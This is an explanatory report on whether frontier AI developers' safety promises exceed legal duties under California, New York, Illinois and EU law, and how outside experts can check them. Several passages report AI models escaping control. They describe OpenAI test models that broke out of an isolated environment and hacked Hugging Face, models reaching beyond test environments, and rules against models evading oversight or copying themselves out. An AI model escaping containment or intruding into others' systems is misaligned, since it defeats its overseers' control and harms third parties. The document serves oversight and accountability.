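# Whether AI developers' safety commitments go beyond the law, and how outside experts can check

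## How safety promises became partly law

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published promises about how they will handle severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or systems that escape their developers' control. At first, companies that broke these promises risked little besides their reputations. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made part of what they promised mandatory. Readers now often can't tell from a commitment's wording whether it is voluntary or required by law.

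California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can therefore be a frontier developer in the ordinary sense and still be exempt from some of the rules.

### The documents

A voluntary safety policy is a developer's own set of rules for severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a typical example, names areas of danger (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself) and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during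 development.

A compliance framework may look much like a voluntary policy, but the developer writes it to satisfy a legal duty to have such a framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are examples. The title doesn't reliably show which kind a document is. Microsoft also has a Frontier Governance Framework, but published it as a voluntary policy before SB 53 became law.

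Other documents report what a developer has done. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic reported trials of how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, tests of whether it could automate part of acquiring a pathogen, and its score on a public set of laboratory questions. Anthropic uses the term "risk report" for its broader, periodic assessment of the overall risk from its models, which it publishes with redactions. Both kinds of document can contain evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company also writes that evidence.

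### From pledges to statutes

The first promises were voluntary safety commitments that President Biden's White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023 and from a second group in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares this precedent with the 2026 accord. The companies agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announced one more signatory a year later. The commitments were short statements of intent, and researchers have since scored how well the companies kept them, with uneven results.

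A more detailed kind of promise appeared in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea had come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under such a policy, the developer names a dangerous capability and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having it, the developer tightens the security around the model's weights and the safeguards on its use. If the developer cannot put those protections in place, it holds back deployment, and under some policies it also stops development.

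At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The commitments bound them politically, but not legally, to publish policies of this sort. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Outsiders can see the gap between twenty signatories and twelve policies without any access to the companies.

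The twelve policies also differ a good deal in what they contain. METR went through them for nine elements:

| Element | Policies that contain it, of twelve |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
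| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |

The elements that every company has adopted are the ones that commit it to least. An update rule places little burden on a company, whereas a condition for halting development could make it fall behind its competitors. The total of twelve is generous because it includes Cohere, whose framework deals largely with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs rather than the catastrophes that the Seoul commitments were meant to address. The table also counts only the wording of the policies, and it dates from 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR read.

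Legislators then adopted the approach of these voluntary policies. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law providing for safety audits. SB 53 and the Code of Practice resemble the voluntary policies closely enough that METR prints passages from all of them together under the same headings.

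### What "we did it first" is worth

On 8 September 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, Anthropic (2025) endorsed it in a post and wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as examples, and pointed to similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

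The claim is fair for those examples. Anthropic had a published safety policy for two years before any American statute required one. But the post lists five things the bill would require, and the examples match only two of them, the published framework and the report that accompanies a new model. The other three are reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days (with confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use), protecting whistleblowers, and paying penalties for breaking the framework. The post names no earlier Anthropic practice that corresponds to these three, though penalties could hardly have had a voluntary equivalent.

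The same act can therefore be voluntary one year and required the next. If a large developer publishes a framework for catastrophic risk in 2025 and again in 2026, California law requires only the second publication, even if the text is word for word the same. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that publishes an identical document in 2026 is still doing more than that provision of SB 53 requires. Whether a commitment goes beyond the law depends on what the law required of that developer, for that model, on that date.

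SB 53 lets developers decide much of what goes into their compliance frameworks, then penalises them for departing from those frameworks. A company that includes an unusually demanding promise has gone beyond what the law made it say, but the law requires it to keep that promise for as long as it remains in the framework.

A company's early start is decent evidence of its inclinations in 2023, but weaker evidence of what it would do in 2026 if the law vanished. Anthropic suggested a reason when it argued for SB 53, saying that without a legal requirement, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". If that is right, the law is valuable because it stops companies from cutting back under competitive pressure. It also means that companies can no longer earn credit for maintaining these programs, since the law forbids them to cut back.

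A sceptic could add that a law which formalises the leading companies' habits requires roughly what they were already doing. Anthropic itself thought the law should require more detail about tests and mitigations, and it warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models.

### The White House Accord

Companies continued to make voluntary promises after the statutes passed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

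The accord is one page long, excluding signatures, and commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into technical systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside body assesses the same things. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the clause on break-ins with recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

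Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also leaves the most important terms open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a method of testing. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording at length, and it calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which is looser than the headlines about audits suggest. An audit checks a company's conduct against stated criteria and ends in a written conclusion, whereas an outside firm might satisfy the accord just by running some tests on a model. Because the outside body reports to the company's board, the public learns the result only if the company publishes it.

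AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, so it is debatable how much is new. Illinois has written safety audits into law, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers see many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. It could lead to a federal law, as the policies of 2023 led to SB 53, but nothing obliges Congress to pass one. Critics interviewed by AP did not want to wait. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Crowell & Moring's lawyers also warn that the promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

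The follow-up so far has been mostly organisational. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

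These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor and who it is. But the dates do not settle what the auditor may see or what standard it will apply, and the companies will write the minimum standards.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about safety commitments tend to conflate three things that require different evidence. Hiring an auditor under the accord is a useful example for distinguishing them.

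An outside expert can check whether a promised audit goes beyond the law by finding out which statutes applied to the company at the time, whether any of them already required an audit, and whether the promised audit covers more than the required one. This takes patience and some legal reading, but most of the material is public. A company can promise far more than the law demands and then do none of it, so the comparison does not show what the company did.

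Outsiders need evidence from inside the company to check whether it keeps its promise. A press release can show that it hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor saw the monitoring records or whether anyone fixed the faults the auditor found. The same is true of legal duties, because a company may not comply with the law.

The last and hardest question is whether the measure reduces risk. A company might give a competent auditor everything it asks for and pass, while its models can still break into other people's systems because the audited controls were the wrong ones. A legal minimum that every developer meets may also prevent more harm than an ambitious promise from one of them. Outside experts can therefore infer very little about a measure's effect from its legal status. They need someone to test the measure itself, for example by checking whether monitoring catches a model that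 tries to leave its test environment.

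## Finding out what the law requires

The quickest way to find out what the law required of a company, for a given model on a given day, is to start with METR's summary of the four laws, updated on 28 July 2026. METR warns that the summary is no substitute for the legal texts, and even careful secondary sources sometimes contain errors. For example, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists filing disclosure statements with the state among the duties that Illinois shares with California and New York, but a chart in the same briefing shows no such duty in California. The chart is correct, because the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, does not require developers to file a disclosure statement.

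Secondary sources also disagree about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. METR says New York requires a more detailed framework than California does, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's briefing, calls the required frameworks identical. Either reading is understandable, because the two statutes list the same ten topics but word the requirement differently. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches the topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles them. A vague paragraph might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Much will depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules under the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE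 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### Who and what the laws cover

New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California, 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold well after its first training run. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

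The $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties is based on the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control. xAI's status therefore depends on SpaceX's revenue as well as its own, because SpaceX now owns it.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and it applies to models that a company deploys or will deploy in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The law requires less of a developer for any model it keeps out of the EU.

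| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act, with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Above 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions |
| Harms that count | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Same as California | Same as California | "Significant impact" through weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence or harmful manipulation |
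| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who supervises | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | European Commission, through the AI Office |
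| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion is 3% of that turnover, or $600 million. Fines under California's SB 53 are small by comparison. California can fine only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a single violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies. The state laws set the maximum per violation, so fines for a series of violations could add up.

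In all three states, the penalty clauses for these duties cover only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

Outsiders can usually find or estimate a company's revenue, but computing power is harder to find out because developers often don't disclose it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Illinois will give outsiders a more direct way to check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which they need from 1 January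 2027.

The state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. Because the laws cover risks, a developer has to assess these dangers before anyone gets hurt.

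Whether a voluntary promise goes beyond the law depends partly on which harms the law covers. A commitment to test whether a model can manipulate people on a large scale goes beyond what the American statutes require, but harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must assess.

### Three kinds of duty

Legal duties on frontier developers differ in how much discretion they leave the company. Disclosure duties require a developer to publish information or report it to a regulator. Other duties require it to follow its own framework, whose content it largely chose. A third kind sets the required standard in the rules themselves, so the company can't lower it by rewriting its own documents.

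SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a framework, send summaries and incident reports to the state, and release a transparency report on each new model. The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. As the statute is worded, a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part, provided its framework had not promised otherwise.

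The duty to follow one's own framework constrains companies more. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of third parties. But SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should lie or how strong a safeguard must be. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins describe the passage on third parties as a "self-described policy commitment", and that description fits most of the ten topics.

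A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not forbid changes that weaken the framework. An expert who wants to hold a company to its promises therefore needs the version that applied at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the published copy, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

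The state laws also contain some fixed standards. Incident reports have deadlines, and Illinois will require an independent audit from 2028. All three laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. None of the laws specifies how dangerous a model may be, which tests it must pass, or which attackers its security must withstand.

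The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to compliance frameworks. Suppose a large developer claims in a voluntary safety policy that it screens all internal use of its models for signs of sabotage, but it doesn't. The duty to follow its own compliance framework may not cover that policy, but the ban could. The ban is harder to apply to a broken promise, because the company may have meant it when it wrote it. An expert reading a voluntary policy should therefore separate claims about what the company does now from statements about what it will do.

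The Code of Practice has more rules of the third kind. According to METR, a signatory's security must protect its models against at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including any model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The signatory should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Its most capable models then need outside evaluation at least every six months. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release.

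These rules still leave a lot to judgement. Access and resources have to be "adequate" and safeguards "appropriate", and each signatory sets out how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Unlike a developer under SB 53, it must then justify its decision to the AI Office in a report on each model. The AI Office can dispute that justification, whereas California's Attorney General can mainly check whether a company published what it had to, told the truth and followed its own rules.

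The Code's content requirements are more demanding than those of the state laws, but it entitles outside experts to see less. The state laws require companies to publish their frameworks, while a signatory of the Code sends its framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### A company that has not signed: Meta

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. Meta has not, but the Code is only one way to comply with the EU AI Act, which binds every company whose models it covers, whether or not the company has signed. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, evaluate and secure the models, and track and report serious incidents.

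By staying outside the Code, Meta has given up a ready-made way to show that it complies with the Act. Article 55 requires a company outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), an earlier version of METR's guide, quotes the Commission's guidelines on what this involves. Under these guidelines, the company should explain how its measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

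The Code influences Meta's legal minimum but doesn't define it. If Meta skips one of the Code's measures, it hasn't automatically broken the law, since it may have a substitute that works as well. If Meta adopts a measure that closely matches the Code, an expert shouldn't count it as going beyond the law just because Meta never signed the Code, since the measure may be how Meta complies with the Act. The American state laws apply to Meta as they do to its competitors.

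Signing was voluntary, but signatories had to meet the underlying legal duties either way. A company that advertises its signature as a safety commitment is describing which of two ways it chose to comply with the law.

### Models that only the company uses

A model can do damage before customers can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke out of an environment meant to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers also use their newest models for their own research and programming, sometimes long before release.

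SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving an outsider the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report.

The law covers such use in other ways. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the danger that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" is a weakness because it covers only the assessments a developer makes. The statute sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly the developer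 must assess the risk, so both depend on the framework.

The company may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule. In California it only has to tell the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to the new schedule.

All three states exempt these summaries from public records requests. An outside expert can read what the framework says about internal use and can ask a company whether it sent its summaries on time, but has no right to see the summaries. A company that publishes its own assessment of internal risks therefore goes beyond what the state laws require.

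European coverage has more gaps. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a model that a company builds purely for its own research and never sells could fall outside the rules. But METR reads the Act as binding companies that expect to deploy a model in the EU, and the Code's security measures can apply during development, becoming stricter as the model nears completion. For a very capable model that stays inside the company indefinitely, California's confidential summaries cover more than the EU rules do.

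### Enforcement so far

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Outside experts cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework, although anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits. From 2027, the California office must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, using anonymised, combined figures. New York's reports start in 2028, and Illinois's start by January 2029.

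California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has already sued one frontier developer, OpenAI, though on more general grounds. He filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which does not mention SB 53, adds that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

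Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The gap exists partly because most kinds of critical safety incident, as the law defines them, involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at another company can be serious without causing any of these. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

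The lawsuit shows that the legal minimum includes laws that aren't specific to AI. SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties, so a developer can comply with all of it and still lose a case like this one. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. If a court agrees, a company could be held liable for a misleading voluntary promise even if that promise appears in no compliance framework. These are still allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson told AP that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the hack.

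The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models took effect a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A developer that ignored the rules in early 2026 was already breaking the law, but the AI Office could not yet act against it. A request for information is an early step in supervision and doesn't mean that the AI Office has found a breach.

### What Congress could change

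SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (pre-empts) it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government. Outsiders may not know those terms, so they may be unable to determine fully what the law requires of a company with large government contracts.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined the choices California faced in November 2026, when the state was still putting its law into practice. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill before Congress when Crowell & Moring's lawyers discussed it alongside the White House accord, and the "Great American AI Act" is a draft. Neither changes a developer's legal duties unless Congress passes it. An expert establishing the legal minimum on a particular day should check whether Congress has passed either by then and, if so, read its clause on state law first.

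Federal rules can also replace some state duties if the state allows it. California and New York may designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as their own rules on incident reporting, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal version. Illinois allows an equivalent federal regime to replace its whole act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

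This mechanism can make voluntary guidance legally binding on a particular company. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated guidance document, failing to do so violates the state statute. Without such a step, voluntary federal schemes are not part of the legal minimum. For example, President Trump set up a government review of new frontier models by executive order in June 2026. Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary, so a company that submits a model is doing more than that order requires.

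### One release, three dates

Suppose a US company earned $2 billion in 2025 and has signed the Code. On 10 December 2026 it releases a new model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to customers across the United States and the EU.

On that day, California's law applies in full. The company must have a published framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must publish the transparency report no later than the release, though it may put the required information in a system card. It must also continue its quarterly summaries of internal risks and report most critical safety incidents within 15 days.

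The EU's rules also apply, and the AI Office can enforce them. Before the release, the company should have sent the AI Office a report justifying the model's remaining risks, and it should have had outside evaluators test the model unless the exception for similarly safe models applied. New York's and Illinois's laws don't require anything from the company yet.

Both of those laws take effect on 1 January 2027, the date the New York State Senate's online code gives for the whole RAISE Act. From then on, the company needs a framework detailed enough for New York and a current disclosure statement in each state. It must send both regulators summaries of internal risks and report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. California still allows 15 days, but that makes little practical difference to a company that already has to tell New York within three days.

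Latham & Watkins' chart gives only two dates for Illinois, 2027 for disclosure and 2028 for the framework and audit. In the statute, the 2028 date applies only to the framework and audit. The sections on transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and incident reports have no later date, so they appear to bind from the start of 2027. The transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028, but this company already has one because of California law.

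The company does not need to publish a new transparency report in January for its December model. Both states require a report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the next one is due with the company's next release or major update. One report can satisfy all three states if it includes the machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require its own framework and a yearly independent audit of whether the company follows the required procedures. The framework should take this company little extra work, since its ten topics match California's, but the audit is a new requirement. If the company hires an auditor in December 2026 to check whether it follows its framework, no state law yet requires that audit.

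A smaller company that trained a similar model but earned $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026 could face a bigger change at the start of 2027. In December 2026, under SB 53, it must report incidents and publish a short transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. On 1 January, its 2026 revenue becomes the figure that counts, and it becomes a large frontier developer. It must then publish a framework in California and New York and include risk assessments in its transparency reports, and it can be fined for breaking its own rules.

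## Testing whether a promise exceeds the law

Once an expert knows what the law required of a company on a given day, they can compare a particular promise with it. Companies often word promises like legal duties, and a single sentence can mix what the law requires with what the company added. Six steps, taken in order, help separate the two.

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) states, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months."

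### The six steps

The expert starts by quoting the promise word for word, with the version and date of the document. Anthropic issued five versions of this policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and some of the edits changed the company's promises. Before July, it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a "minimally-redacted" copy to the rest of those staff. An expert who quoted an earlier version after July could accuse the company of breaking a promise it had already changed.

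The second step is to restate the promise as a claim that evidence could prove false. This is easy with the example, because the promise is broken if more than six months pass without a new report, and anyone can check the publication dates. The passage "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cannot be restated this way, because OpenAI would not contradict it even by consulting no experts.

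Other promises turn out to be narrower when restated. Anthropic promises a full external review whenever a risk report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted", but Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies judge whether a report meets those conditions. An outsider could prove that Anthropic broke the promise only by showing that it judged both conditions met and then held no review.

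A promise with a numerical limit may still be open to dispute. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company safety policies. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. A good restatement therefore specifies which models the promise covers, preferably before a model is released.

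Third, the expert looks for the nearest legal duty. SB 53 has two that resemble Anthropic's promise. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and every three months it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal risks. Neither duty requires a company to publish a regular assessment of the overall risk from its models.

This search should cover every law that applies to the company, because a company may have a strong legal duty even where its own promise is weak. OpenAI's sentence about external experts doesn't commit it to anything, but OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for independent evaluators to test most new frontier models.

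The fourth step is to check that the legal duty applies to the company and model in question on the relevant date. For example, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The closest legal duty is an audit that Illinois will not require until 2028. Even then, the audit will cover the framework that state law requires, so a review of Anthropic's voluntary policy could still go further.

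Fifth, the expert asks whether the law sets the content of the promise or only requires the company to say something on the subject. OpenAI promises to reassess its compliance framework at least once every 12 months, an interval set by California's SB 53. OpenAI also defines three tiers of cyber capability in the same document. The law requires it to describe its thresholds but lets it decide where to set them.

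The last step is to find out what happens if the company breaks or withdraws the promise. Anthropic can withdraw its promise of regular risk reports without a regulator's agreement. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic then publishes the new version of the policy by the day it takes effect.

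### Five classes of promise

The answers sort promises into five classes.

| Class | Example | If the company breaks it | If the company wants to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | OpenAI's promise to reassess its compliance framework every 12 months | It breaks the law and may face a fine | It can't, while the law applies |
| Required in form, chosen in content | OpenAI's definitions of its cyber tiers | It may face a fine for departing from its own framework | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
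| Beyond the law and binding | A yearly outside audit that a company promised in its California framework in 2026 (hypothetical) | It may face a fine for departing from its own framework | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Beyond the law and revocable | Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months | It faces no fine for the breach alone, but may be liable if it misled people | It follows its own procedure |
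| Mere aim | The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | It loses some credibility | It can change the goal |

The second and third classes have the same legal consequences, but companies deserve different amounts of credit for them. A company must address capability thresholds, so defining one is partly compliance. No state law yet requires an audit of whether a company follows its framework, so a company that promised one in 2026 would have chosen to make itself liable.

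Real examples of the third class are harder to find. OpenAI describes a security programme that protects both training data and model weights, but SB 53 only requires the framework to cover the weights. Protecting the training data is arguably an extra promise in a binding document. OpenAI could reply that the statutory framework consists only of its measures against catastrophic risk, and that the rest of the document is background.

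Aims are worth recording even though nobody can enforce them. Anthropic writes that its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", but it promises to report whether it achieves them, so it could miss a goal and still keep its promise by saying so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

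An expert needs to split many promises into parts before classifying them. For example, "We publish a detailed system card with every new model" combines a legal duty to publish certain facts with a voluntary promise of detail, so the two parts belong in different classes.

### Companies with two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each divided their promises between a compliance framework and a voluntary safety policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and writes that it is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It serves as the framework required by SB 53 in California and as the public summary of a framework required by the Code in Europe. In the post announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework, which remains separate, includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

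Anthropic made the same division earlier. It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major developer had published such a plan. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it went beyond the law or differed from it.

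California can seek a fine if OpenAI breaks a promise in its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework doesn't by itself violate OpenAI's duty to follow the compliance framework.

OpenAI's highest risk levels are an example. The Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The compliance framework describes a comparable top tier for cyberattacks but lists no safeguards for it. In that document, OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". If OpenAI trained a Critical model without the promised safeguards, it would clearly break its voluntary policy, but California's Attorney General would have to build a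 case on the compliance framework's much vaguer wording.

The boundary between the two documents isn't always clear. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments. The Attorney General could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the compliance framework, while OpenAI could call it a suggestion for further reading. An expert might provisionally class the appendix's promises as revocable and note the doubt.

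A developer's voluntary policy can also cover less than its legal compliance framework. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks as well as nuclear and radiological threats. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would therefore miss promises that California can enforce.

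OpenAI's compliance framework likewise covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not list among its main areas of danger. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it, so there is little to enforce.

### When a voluntary promise can still create liability

A company may be liable for misleading statements in a voluntary policy. The text of SB 53 in the legal database Counsel Stack forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their compliance frameworks. A separate, general ban covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, wherever they appear. Anthropic could therefore violate the general ban if it falsely claimed to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, provided the claim concerned catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

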